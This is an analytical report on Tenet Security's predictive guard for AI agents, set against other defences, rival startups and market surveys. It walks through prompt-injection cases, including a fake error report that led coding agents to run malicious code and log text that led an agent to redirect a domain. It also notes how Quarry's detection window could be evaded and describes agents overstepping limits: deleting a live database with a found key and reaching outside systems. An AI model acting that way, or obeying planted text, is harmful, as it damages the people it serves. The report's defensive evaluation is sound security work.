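DreamGuard's false-alarm rate varied widely between tests. It flagged 3.7% of new safe runs on the test that supplied its training data. With the same settings, it flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs on three tests by other teams. The 3.7% probably represents one false alarm in 27 safe runs, because every detection and false-alarm rate that Lin and colleagues report for that test is a multiple of 1/27. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

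SafePred also looked much weaker when Lin and colleagues tested it, flagging between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. They were promoting a competing system, and they scored recorded runs, whereas Chen and colleagues let the agent respond to advice. Still, a customer who had read only the original 97.6% would have expected much better results.

Real attackers also adjust each attempt based on the result of the last one. Tests with attackers who adapt have generally found defences much weaker than fixed tests suggested. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, the average success rate of the best attack on one small model rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that some defences built into the design of the whole system still gave protection.

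Most of the results for predictive guards come from fixed tests, though one of the four tests Xiong and colleagues used includes attacks that adjust over several turns. A forecast might be harder to fool than a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, because the forecast is about what the action will do. But the forecasting model reads much of the same text as the agent, so text that misleads one could mislead both. Tenet has not published a test of whether this happens.

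The defence paper *RAISED* (2026) sets a good standard for reporting such tests. It describes an adaptive attack that failed because the attacking software never got a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### A trial that could settle Tenet's claim

Tenet is really making two claims: that its product prevents harm, and that it does so by predicting. A trial that only switched the whole product on and off would test the claim about harm. If the product worked, the credit might still belong to an ordinary check. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that a fixed checker, which reviewed each tool call before it ran, reduced unsafe actions at some cost in accuracy. The trial therefore needs three groups of agents, with the same models, permissions and tasks:

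- agents with the company's usual security tools
- agents that also have Tenet's sensor and quick checks, with the simulation switched off
- agents that have the complete product

The organisers would assign tasks to the groups at random and run them on realistic copies of a company's systems, so that agents could cause damage without hurting anyone. Most tasks should be ordinary work. The rest should include planted instructions, honest mistakes such as a mislabelled database, runaway spending, and jobs that an agent can finish only by exceeding its authority. Tenet shouldn't see these cases beforehand, and the scorers shouldn't know which group an agent was in.

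A live trial at a customer would be more realistic than staged cases but hard to justify. If ten actions in a million were harmful, each group would need about 4.7 million actions for an 80% chance of detecting that the product had halved the rate. The customer would also have to let harmful actions go ahead in the unprotected group. A staged trial would need about 200 cases per group to detect a fall from 20% to 10% in the share that end in harm, and about 900 to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%. These should be different cases, because running one case 200 times mostly measures how the product handles that case.

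Two outside bodies could run the trial separately, as public institutes have done in other tests of agents. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents on the same scenarios, each using software it had built itself (Singapore AISI, 2026). No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often finished a task but looked at data they didn't need or sent data to the wrong person, so the institutes recommend scoring safety and capability separately. They also found that some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. Automated judges sometimes misread the results, so people would need to check a sample of the scores in Tenet's trial.

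There is no settled standard yet for testing agents' security. *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes methods that include attacks across many scenarios and re-enactments of whole sessions.

After the fixed cases, skilled attackers should get the same amount of time against each group and be free to change their approach. The published results should then include:

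- the share of staged cases that ended in harm in each group, separately for each kind of harm and with the margin of error
- unsafe actions along the way, since counting only completed harmful tasks misses them
- the share of ordinary tasks that agents finished correctly, and how many harmless actions the product blocked
- how many of the correct blocks depended on the simulation, and how often its forecast was right
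- the typical delay and the slowest 1%, on named hardware, with a separate figure for actions that went to the simulation
- how often the adapting attackers succeeded, and how many attempts they had

If the product blocked none of 3,000 harmless actions, its true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless actions, again with none blocked.

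The most important test would compare the complete product with the version without simulation, at settings where agents finish about the same amount of ordinary work. If the complete product prevented clearly more harm, Tenet would have good evidence that prediction helps prevent harm. If the two did equally well, customers might still want the product, but its value would come from a good sensor and a quick check rather than from prediction.

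## What other defences are there, and what would they have stopped?

A company can protect its agents without using prediction. It can limit what an agent can access, cut it off from most of the internet, require a person to approve its commands, or run it in a closed environment. It can also choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, or build the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. Many of these measures are free to install. Their main drawback is that the agent does less or waits more.

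Three cases are useful for testing each defence. In Tenet's original Agentjacking attack, a fake error report led coding agents to run a stranger's program. In its Cloudflare attack, text in a firewall log led an agent to redirect a company's domain. In the PocketOS case, a coding agent found a key and deleted the live database, with no attacker involved.

### Least privilege

Least privilege makes a harmful action impossible, so nobody has to detect it. It works best against the Cloudflare attack, which relied on the agent's permission to change settings. SC Media reports that the hijacked agent had one connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another for changing its settings. An administrator could remove the second connection, and the agent could still review blocked requests.

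It helps less against the fake error report, because a coding agent that can't run programs isn't much use for fixing bugs. A company could still limit what a malicious program can steal, for example by keeping only short-lived keys to a test system on the developer's computer.

Ordinary permissions are coarse, so some companies put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Zorz (2026), in *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, interviewed Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, about one such design. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials. The checkpoint assesses each request by which agent made it, what it is trying to access and how sensitive the data is. It might allow a read-only query to a live database, hold a write for approval and refuse a deletion.

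A checkpoint would have saved PocketOS only if the deletion had gone through it. The agent found a key in the code and used it, and a checkpoint can't block a request that bypasses it. A company using a checkpoint also has to remove stray keys or close the other routes to the database.

Assaraf would also limit what agents read. His team tries to give an agent only the information it needs for the current step. They test extra material and leave it out if it barely improves the agent's work but makes planted instructions succeed more often. This is a sensible test, but the company needs a set of tasks and attacks to run it.

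### Blocking outbound connections

An agent that can't contact a stranger's server can't download a program from it or send it stolen passwords. Companies typically block such contact by sending all of the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections only to addresses on an approved list. cplt, an open-source tool for confining coding agents, works this way.

Deciding what goes on the list is difficult. Tenet's researchers put their program on npm, which many developers need every day. If npm is on the list, the agent can download the malicious program. The proxy should still stop the program from sending what it finds to the attacker's own server, but the program could damage files or change code before anyone noticed.

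An attacker may also be able to send data through a permitted site. A code-hosting service, for example, accepts uploads from any account, including one the attacker controls. A proxy that checks only the site's name would treat such an upload as normal traffic.

The filter can also have faults. According to SC Media, in the Claude Desktop flaw Tenet found, the gateway that controls outgoing traffic accepted an access token from the attacker's own environment. OpenAI's agents likewise got online through a flaw in their package service.

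Blocking is still one of the best defences relative to its drawbacks, which are failed installations, documentation the agent can't open, and the time someone spends updating the list. It doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack, and a coding agent can do much of its work with access to only a short list of sites.

None of this would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the domain through Cloudflare's own service, which it had to reach to do its job.

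### Human approval

A person can refuse a harmful command if she understands it and is paying attention. This might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because a request to delete a live database during a routine task should alarm almost anyone, as long as the request makes clear that the database is live.

The fake error report is harder for a person to catch. The developer has just asked the agent to fix some errors, so it would be natural to approve a diagnostic program whose name resembles a genuine Sentry package. At Nutrient, the coding agent flagged the imitation to the engineer, which suggests that a person is not always the better judge of what is safe to run.

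People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Checking 200 agent actions a day at ten seconds each would take about 33 minutes and interrupt the user 200 times.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Cisco's *Block secret exfiltration from Cursor*, a guide to its security tool DefenseClaw, describes how the tool blocks actions in its most serious category and pauses those one level below until a person decides. This lets people focus on the cases that need their attention, but they are never asked about an attack that the tool rates as minor.

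Approval also has to cover the right actions. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent made its changes through an MCP connection, so a setting that requires approval only for commands on the developer's computer might miss them.

### Isolated environments

An agent in a sandbox, or isolated environment, can access only the files it has been given. If the agent runs a malicious program, the program can't read the developer's email or the keys kept elsewhere on the machine. A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient, because the agent needs to ask permission less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests in its own use of Claude Code by 84%.

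Isolation does not protect the files an agent needs for its work. Apache, the open-source software foundation, has a setup guide for a project whose agents handle reports of security flaws that are still secret. The guide warns that an ordinary agent session could leak cloud credentials and email access, either by accident or because of instructions hidden in a report. According to the guide, isolation "does not eliminate that risk; it reduces it to the project tree", the folder the agent works in.

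PocketOS had left its key in the code that the agent was scanning, so isolating the agent's files would not have protected the key. The tool cplt also hides certain files inside the project, such as those that usually hold passwords and keys. That helps only if the developers put the key in such a file and not in ordinary code.

A sandbox can also have internet access without its operators realising it. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test after a configuration error gave it internet access. Assaraf lists four controls outside the model that were missing: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials, and an independent check before each action. Network isolation is easy to test before starting an agent, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

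For the Cloudflare attack, isolation makes almost no difference. The domain settings were never on the developer's computer.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

AI laboratories train models to resist prompt injection by planting instructions in practice tasks and rewarding the model for continuing with the user's request. Customers get this protection without installing anything. The training makes models only slightly less useful, although a model trained too strictly may ignore a document's legitimate instructions, such as the steps for installing a program.

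The laboratories report some of their results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied widely by setting. No attack succeeded in the coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

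If the attempts had been independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance each time would have reached 79% after about eight attempts. It took 200, which suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. A customer should look for the attack success rate after many attempts, since an attacker can keep trying.

The perfect coding result seems hard to reconcile with Tenet's Cloudflare attack, which succeeded 90% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same generation. The difference in models may explain part of the gap, and changing a domain after reading a firewall log is unlike the tasks in a coding test. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which are probably harder to fool, but a low attack success rate in one setting is poor evidence about another.

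Training models to resist planted text would not have stopped the PocketOS incident, which involved none. Laboratories can also train models to be more careful with deletions, but that is a separate skill.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to design the system so that little harm results. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models with an ordinary program between them. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting.

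1. The first model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program that will find the meeting notes, get Bob's address and the document's name from them, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary program, runs those steps in order. It fetches the notes but doesn't show them to the first model.
3. The second model reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name in a fixed format. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
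4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from that value keeps the label.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. It might refuse to send a confidential document to an address that came from notes a stranger could edit, or ask the employee first.

Planted text in the notes can't add a step, because the first model has already written the program. It can still corrupt a value, for example by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. The labels and policies are meant to catch that.

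On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks is modest, but the guarantees are limited. They depend on someone writing good policies, and they don't stop a poisoned document from causing a false summary.

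CaMeL suits the Cloudflare case well. Reviewing blocked traffic doesn't require changing the domain, so there would be no reason for the first model's program to include that step. It suits debugging much less, because a developer wants the agent to read an error and work out what to do next. The first model could plan to extract a file name and line number from the report, but it couldn't act on anything unexpected there. CaMeL would probably stop the stranger's program from running, but might well leave the bug unfixed.

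Agents defended this way lose performance quickly as their tasks become more open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 follow-up by Hanna Foerster and colleagues, adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write out every branch of the task before it sees the screen. On OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers also found a new weakness, in which a misleading element on the screen makes the agent take the wrong branch of its plan.

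A company could adopt part of this idea without rebuilding its agents. One agent could read the logs and another could change the settings, with only fixed values such as a date or an address passing between them. Free text wouldn't be safe to pass on. In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, the fake fix became more convincing when Sentry's own AI agent repeated it.

### Cisco's Project Quarry

Cisco released a different kind of defence, Project Quarry, in October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that show up only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions. Quarry is free to use and modify.

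The idea behind Quarry comes from older security tools. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* compares it to Snort and YARA, which let security teams write and share descriptions of network attacks and malicious files. Quarry applies similar descriptions to the record of an agent's session, including its messages, tool calls and the results.

One of Quarry's example rules is meant to catch stolen secrets. An agent may read a file of passwords and may contact an outside server, but contacting the server within four steps of reading the file triggers an alert. Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Here, reading the file moves the machine from waiting to armed. An outside request in the next four steps triggers the alert, and otherwise the machine returns to waiting.

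The choice of four steps is a compromise. An attacker who knows the rule can have the agent do five harmless things in between. A longer window would prevent that but catch more innocent work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of an agent's ordinary actions contact an outside server, independently of one another. The chance that an innocent session triggers the rule after reading the file is then:

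1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% with a window of 4 steps

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% with a window of 50 steps

A list of trusted servers would reduce both figures, at the cost of the same upkeep as a proxy's list.

Quarry's rules can be exact, or they can use a machine learning model to judge whether a passage looks like a planted instruction or to find instructions hidden in an image. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* that Quarry returns the specific actions and passages that triggered an alert, so that someone can check them. Other security tools can use its results to warn, block or quarantine, but Quarry doesn't replace access control or block everything by itself.

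Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense but has yet to show how well it works on a real attack. Antipov writes that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the Hugging Face intrusion, most of which looked ordinary. The intrusion would therefore be an ideal test, but Cisco hasn't run Quarry on the logs. Instead, Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry's rules might have raised an alert. This is weak evidence, because a rule is much easier to write after reading how the attack happened.

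#### Written rules or prediction?

Quarry examines what an agent has already done, while Tenet says its Agent-side Simulation predicts what an action will cause. This difference matters less than it seems for many attacks. For example, either method could stop an agent that has just read a password file when it tries to contact a stranger's server.

Because people can read rules, a security team can find out exactly why a rule blocked something, test the rule on last month's sessions, correct it and share it with other companies. Tenet's customers, by contrast, have to trust a forecast whose accuracy Tenet hasn't published.

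Prediction should do better with harm that no rule describes, such as an innocently named script that wipes a database. Quarry would have a similar problem with the fake error report. The stranger's program does the stealing itself, so the session record might show only a command to run a diagnostic tool, with no separate step for reading the passwords. A different rule, against running unfamiliar packages soon after reading an error report, could catch this, but someone would have to think of it first.

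Companies should probably use both approaches. Rules are good for blocking actions that a company never wants, and a forecast could help with actions that it wants only in some circumstances.

### What would each defence have stopped?

The answers in this table are inferences from how each defence works, not test results.

| Defence | Fake error report | Cloudflare attack | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
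| Least privilege | Limits what the program can steal | Yes, with read-only access | Yes, if no powerful key is within reach |
| Blocking outbound connections | Stops the leak, and the download unless npm is allowed | No | Only if the database's address is not on the list |
| Human approval | Only if the developer spots the fake | Probably, if it covers changes to settings | Probably |
| Isolated environment | Protects files kept outside it | No | No, because the key was in the code |
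| Training against injection | Sometimes | Rarely, in Tenet's test | No |
| CaMeL | Probably, but the bug may stay unfixed | Probably | Possibly, since the agent couldn't change its plan on finding the key |
| Quarry | With a suitable rule | With a suitable rule | With a suitable rule that blocks in time |

No single defence covers all three cases without conditions, but a company that gave its log-reading agent read-only access, restricted its coding agents' connections and kept production keys out of its code would probably have avoided most of the damage in all three.

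### Does Tenet's own advice weaken its case?

Tenet recommends several of these defences itself. After its DEF CON talk, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it advised companies to do four things:

- deny outbound network access by default
- have a person approve any command the agent wants to run
- never let data that an agent reads become an instruction it runs
- assume that any key within the agent's reach is at risk, and review every tool the agent connects to

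The third is a goal that no setting in an ordinary coding agent can guarantee. Designs like CaMeL exist because it is so difficult to achieve.

Tenet also released agent-jackstop, a free set of hardening settings for Cursor and Claude Code. SC Media reports that the settings deny outbound access by default, require approval for every command, tell the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, and block attempts to read credentials. The block on reading credentials also applies to programs that the agent starts, which is important because in Tenet's attack the downloaded program would do the stealing. According to Callahan, companies can install the settings on one computer or manage them centrally, and the main protection is the list of permitted addresses.

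The instruction to distrust tool output is probably the weakest part, because agents in Tenet's own tests ran the program despite similar warnings. It is easy to include, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

Tenet says that denying outbound access "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak." That is awkward for a company selling prediction. If a free setting stops Tenet's best-known attack, a head of security could reasonably use that setting instead of buying Tenet's product.

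Tenet says that "Sandboxes and prompt hardening are not enough", and that the real fix is to watch what an agent is about to do and stop it first. Two good arguments support this. First, agents often need outside access to install packages, read documentation or use a customer's cloud services, and every address a company permits is a possible way out. Second, agents can do serious harm without leaving the systems they are allowed to use. The Cloudflare attack needed no download and no leak, so Tenet's statement about outbound access is accurate but doesn't apply to it.

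These arguments justify checking actions inside permitted systems, but they don't show that the check has to predict anything. Read-only access would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, and requiring a person to approve the change might have stopped it too.

Tenet's case is strongest for an agent that needs write access to do its job. Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its domain settings all day. Read-only access would make the agent useless, and asking a person about every change would remove most of the benefit. A list of allowed addresses doesn't help either, because the agent must be able to reach Cloudflare. The company needs a defence that can tell a good change from a bad one.

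Even here, a simple rule might be enough, such as allowing changes only if they point to servers on a list the company keeps. That would have stopped the redirection in Tenet's demonstration. Prediction would be worth paying for where harmful changes are too varied to list, but Tenet hasn't published evidence of how often its customers face such changes.

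## Who is paying for AI agent security, and who competes with Tenet?

Investors put a lot of money into AI agent security in 2026, but very little went to Tenet. Its $6 million round is the smallest of the six in the table below, all raised by companies that sell security specifically for agents.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Amount | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet Security | 17 June | $6 million | Forecasts where an agent's action leads and blocks harmful ones |
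| Capsule Security | 15 April | $7 million | Monitors agents and enforces limits before their actions complete |
| Manifold | 18 March | $8 million | Watches what agents do on a company's computers |
| Geordie AI | 28 May | $30 million | Security and governance for all of a company's agents |
| AIR Security | 3 September | $50 million | Checks the skills, plugins and MCP servers that agents use |
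| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million | Monitors agents' actions and can block or alter them |

Capsule is the closest match to Tenet. SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security launches with $7M to secure AI agents at runtime* (2026) describes it as another Israeli startup founded in 2025, with a founder who also served in Unit 8200. Manifold is similar in size and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026), also tracks what agents do, not only what people type into them.

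The larger rounds mostly went to older companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A* that Geordie's round was a Series A, which usually follows the seed. The exception is AIR, which had just launched publicly, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. AIR had raised eight times as much as Tenet, which launched in June. AIR's total may cover more than a seed round, because a company can raise several rounds before it launches.

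Two other big rounds are harder to compare because the money also supports older products. WitnessAI raised $58 million in January and launched its agent product the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising $59M, WitnessAI debuts Agentic Security* (2026). HiddenLayer, founded in 2022, protects many kinds of AI system. But SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* reports that the company will invest in securing coding agents, the agents Tenet has studied most.

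Zenity is probably the strongest of the startups. Its chief executive told Gordon (2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*) that the software looks for agents "deviating from their intent", which is close to how Tenet describes its own sensor. Zenity's announcement quotes a satisfied security chief at SoftBank's telecoms company. A SoftBank fund had just invested in Zenity, so he is not an entirely independent reference, and neither are the Tenet advisers who are also investors.

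### What does a seed round buy?

Tenet's $6 million seed round gives it time to find out whether customers will pay. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including computing and office costs, Tenet's staff of eight would cost $2 million a year and the money would last three years. Twenty people would still be a small staff for a company that wants to build a product, run a research group and sell in North America, and with that many the money would last about 14 months. At the same cost per person, Zenity, which has 230 employees, would spend $6 million in under six weeks.

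Tenet therefore can't win by having more salespeople or by supporting every kind of agent first. It needs a few customers who will vouch for it, and probably another round of funding.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no later funding round, newly named customer or sale of the company. The latest substantial news is the Ghostjacking research from August. Less than six months without an announcement is normal for a company this small, so it doesn't suggest either success or trouble.

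### Why publish attacks before selling the defence?

Infosecurity Magazine covered Tenet's research on the Agentjacking attack on 11 June, six days before the product launch, and the DEF CON talk followed in August. Similarly, Capsule published two reports on previously unknown flaws alongside its funding news, according to RegTech Analyst's *Capsule Security raises $7m to secure AI agents at runtime*.

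A new security company has few customers it can name and no record of stopping attacks. Demonstrating a working attack shows that its staff understand the problem, and journalists who might ignore a new product will write about the attack. It also gives the company something to discuss with heads of security who don't know the company. The research can improve the product too, since Tenet says it tests customers' agents with its laboratory's methods.

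Tenet makes more money if people think the danger is large, which can skew what it publishes even without any dishonesty. A company chooses which attacks to study and which number to put in the headline, and it has little reason to publish an attack that its own product would miss. Tenet's rivals have the same incentives. In August, Kramer (2026), the chief executive of the network security company Cato Networks, wrote in Fortune that controlling agents' interactions was becoming "the number one security challenge enterprises face". Cato launched a product for controlling agents in November.

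The usual reply is that other people can check a disclosed attack, and for the attack itself this is a good reply. Sentry acknowledged the problem, and Nutrient's engineers examined a program that worked much as Tenet described. If Agentjacking didn't work, someone would probably have shown that by now.

But the reply covers only what outsiders can repeat. They can plant a fake error report in their own test project, but they can't verify Tenet's figure of "more than 100" or test its product without Tenet's cooperation. The claims that matter most for sales are therefore the hardest to check, so a buyer can reasonably believe the attack works and still ask for separate evidence that the product stops it.

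Tenet deserves some credit for releasing agent-jackstop, since a company that only wanted to frighten people would not give away settings that block its best-known attack.

### Cisco and the other large competitors

Cisco, the founders' former employer, now sells or gives away something for nearly every job that Tenet's product does. On 23 March 2026, three months before Tenet launched, Cisco (2026) announced tools that:

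- find a company's agents and assign each one to a responsible employee
- give agents narrow permissions for a short time and send their tool requests through a checkpoint
- build rules into an agent while developers are writing it, so that the rules apply when it runs

It also released AI Defense: Explorer Edition, a self-service version for developers. The tool attacks their models and applications over several turns of conversation and reports weaknesses before deployment, but it doesn't supervise agents at work.

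Cisco expanded its testing in November. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) explains that a customer describes in plain language what to test for. The software then studies the target, tries attacks and adapts its approach to the responses. Claude Mythos is to suggest attacks and help write them.

Customers will not have direct access to Mythos. They register a target they are allowed to test, and the software tests only that target and records who ordered the test. These limits are a sensible precaution after Mythos 5's break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Cisco's access to Mythos also puts pressure on Tenet, because the founders' main advantage is their expertise in attacking agents, and Cisco can now pay an AI laboratory for some of that expertise.

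Cisco's announcements do not mention forecasting where an action will lead. This may be a gap in its product, or Cisco may have decided that permissions and rules are enough. Its free rule language, Project Quarry, suggests the second explanation.

Cisco's other advantage is that large companies already buy from it. Adding a feature to an existing contract is much easier than getting a startup's sensor approved for every developer's laptop. The AI laboratories can reach customers even more easily. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, comes with Claude Code.

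The market may also have been smaller than the funding suggests. In Cisco's survey of large customers, 85% were experimenting with agents but only 5% had put them into production. Cisco's announcement doesn't give the number of customers surveyed. The survey dates from March or earlier, so the share with agents in production is probably higher now.

### Who has bought AI security startups?

Established security companies have often entered this market by buying other companies. The prices below date from around the time of each deal. F5 announced the price of its deal, and the other prices come from press reports.

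| Buyer | Startup | Deal announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Not announced |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million to $700 million |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | June 2025 | Not announced |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | $300 million to $350 million |
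| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | About $260 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | February 2026 | About $400 million |

AI laboratories have started buying too. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws.

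At least two of these companies published attack research before they were sold. Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant Labs a month after Invariant published its GitHub attack. Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, three months before Cato bought it. Acquirers read this research as well as customers, though it may not have caused either sale.

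These prices are a poor guide to what a company like Tenet might be worth. Most of the startups were further along than Tenet. Prompt Security had raised about $23 million and Aim about $28 million, several times Tenet's total. The table also leaves out startups that nobody bought, and those that run out of money seldom announce it. Where the buyer didn't announce a price, it may have been low.

The deals also made it harder for later startups to find a buyer, because large firms are less likely to pay for a product that overlaps with one they own. SentinelOne, where Sternberg once worked, might be a more likely buyer for an agent security company if it didn't already own an AI security product. Large firms do sometimes buy a second startup to fill a gap, as Palo Alto Networks did with Koi.

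Tenet could raise a larger round and try to become the next Zenity. It could sell early, perhaps to a buyer that mainly wants its staff, or stay small and do one difficult job better than the big platforms. It could also fail, as many seed-funded startups do. Public information doesn't suggest that any of these outcomes is more likely than the others.

### What do security chiefs want and fear?

Several 2026 surveys covered the people Tenet has to sell to. Security companies sponsored most of these surveys, so the questions tend to lead towards the sponsors' products.

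Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their company, which supports Tenet's view that companies lose track of their agents, though not its figure of five times as many. 81% were concerned about AI systems having too much access. Even among those fully confident that they knew where their agents were, about 80% were highly concerned about access.

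When Okta asked which feature mattered most, 29% chose control over who has access to agents. Finding agents and managing their credentials got 20% each. These options unsurprisingly did well, since Okta sells identity and access software. The item closest to Tenet's product was authorising an agent's individual tool calls according to context and intent, and 45% were confident they could do this. If they are right, nearly half of these companies already have some version of what Tenet sells. I suspect many are overconfident, but Tenet would still have to persuade them of that.

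They also worry about threats other than rogue agents. The most common fear was AI-written phishing, which 61% named, while 49% named malicious agents. Only 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes, which would still have been too slow to help PocketOS.

The survey is a weak guide to Tenet's main market, the US, because only 14.1% of respondents, or about 43 people, were there. Okta reports that 74% of them struggled to see which AI identities they had, but the small sample gives that figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

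The consulting firm BCG found that few companies had bought much protection yet. Only 23% monitored agents or logged their actions, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. BCG surveyed 302 respondents in March 2026, according to its slides. These gaps could mean that there is a large untapped market, or that security chiefs have looked at the products and decided to spend the money elsewhere. More than 80% were still increasing their budgets, so a general lack of money is probably not the main reason.

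Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) found that 78% of 650 security chiefs had created dedicated security teams for AI agents, which seems to contradict BCG's finding that fewer than a quarter of companies monitor their agents. But the two surveys asked different people, and a "dedicated team" could mean two existing employees with an added responsibility. BCG asked about a specific control, which leaves less room to overstate. Splunk also belongs to Cisco, which sells security products.

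Survey questions about concern are the least informative, because people who worry about agents won't necessarily pay to secure them. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of security professionals worry about the impact of agents, based on a survey of over 1,500 people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance page.

BCG's findings on suppliers are less encouraging for startups. Most security chiefs had already reduced their number of suppliers in 18 of the 24 product categories BCG tracks. For security tools with AI built in, they preferred the AI laboratories, followed closely by big platforms such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft, with startups far behind. That question was about using AI for security rather than securing AI, but the preference for fewer suppliers would affect Tenet either way. BCG thinks the best product in a category can still win on its own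 and that mid-sized suppliers are most at risk.

### Cato's challenge

A buyer who wants fewer suppliers needs a strong reason to add one. When Cato Networks launched AgentSense on 17 November 2026, it tried to provide that reason with an unusual contest, offering $10,000 to each of the first three people who could beat the product. Contestants hide instructions in material that a protected agent reads, and win if the agent does something outside its original task, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ* (2026).

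Cato Networks (2026) says AgentSense stops harmful actions "before they execute", which is almost exactly Tenet's promise. Its method sounds different, though. AgentSense checks whether an agent's decisions and results still match what the user wanted, and how untrusted text has affected them. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026) reports that AgentSense is part of Cato's larger network security service, and Cato plans to use any weaknesses that contestants find to improve it.

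The contest is better evidence than a fixed test because contestants can adapt their attacks, but it has no published results so far. Even a contest without winners would be hard to interpret, because skilled attackers might not have entered if they could earn more elsewhere. The prizes total $30,000, a tenth of what the security company Gray Swan offered in October for attacks on leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

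Cato would also need to publish how many serious attempts it received and how much ordinary work the agent still finished. CrowdStrike (2026) offered $100,000 in its own contest, but it was a training game with fictional agents, so the results are weak evidence about CrowdStrike's products.

Tenet could afford a similar contest, since Cato's prize money equals half a percent of Tenet's seed round. Contestants could start from two well-known attacks that Tenet already has.
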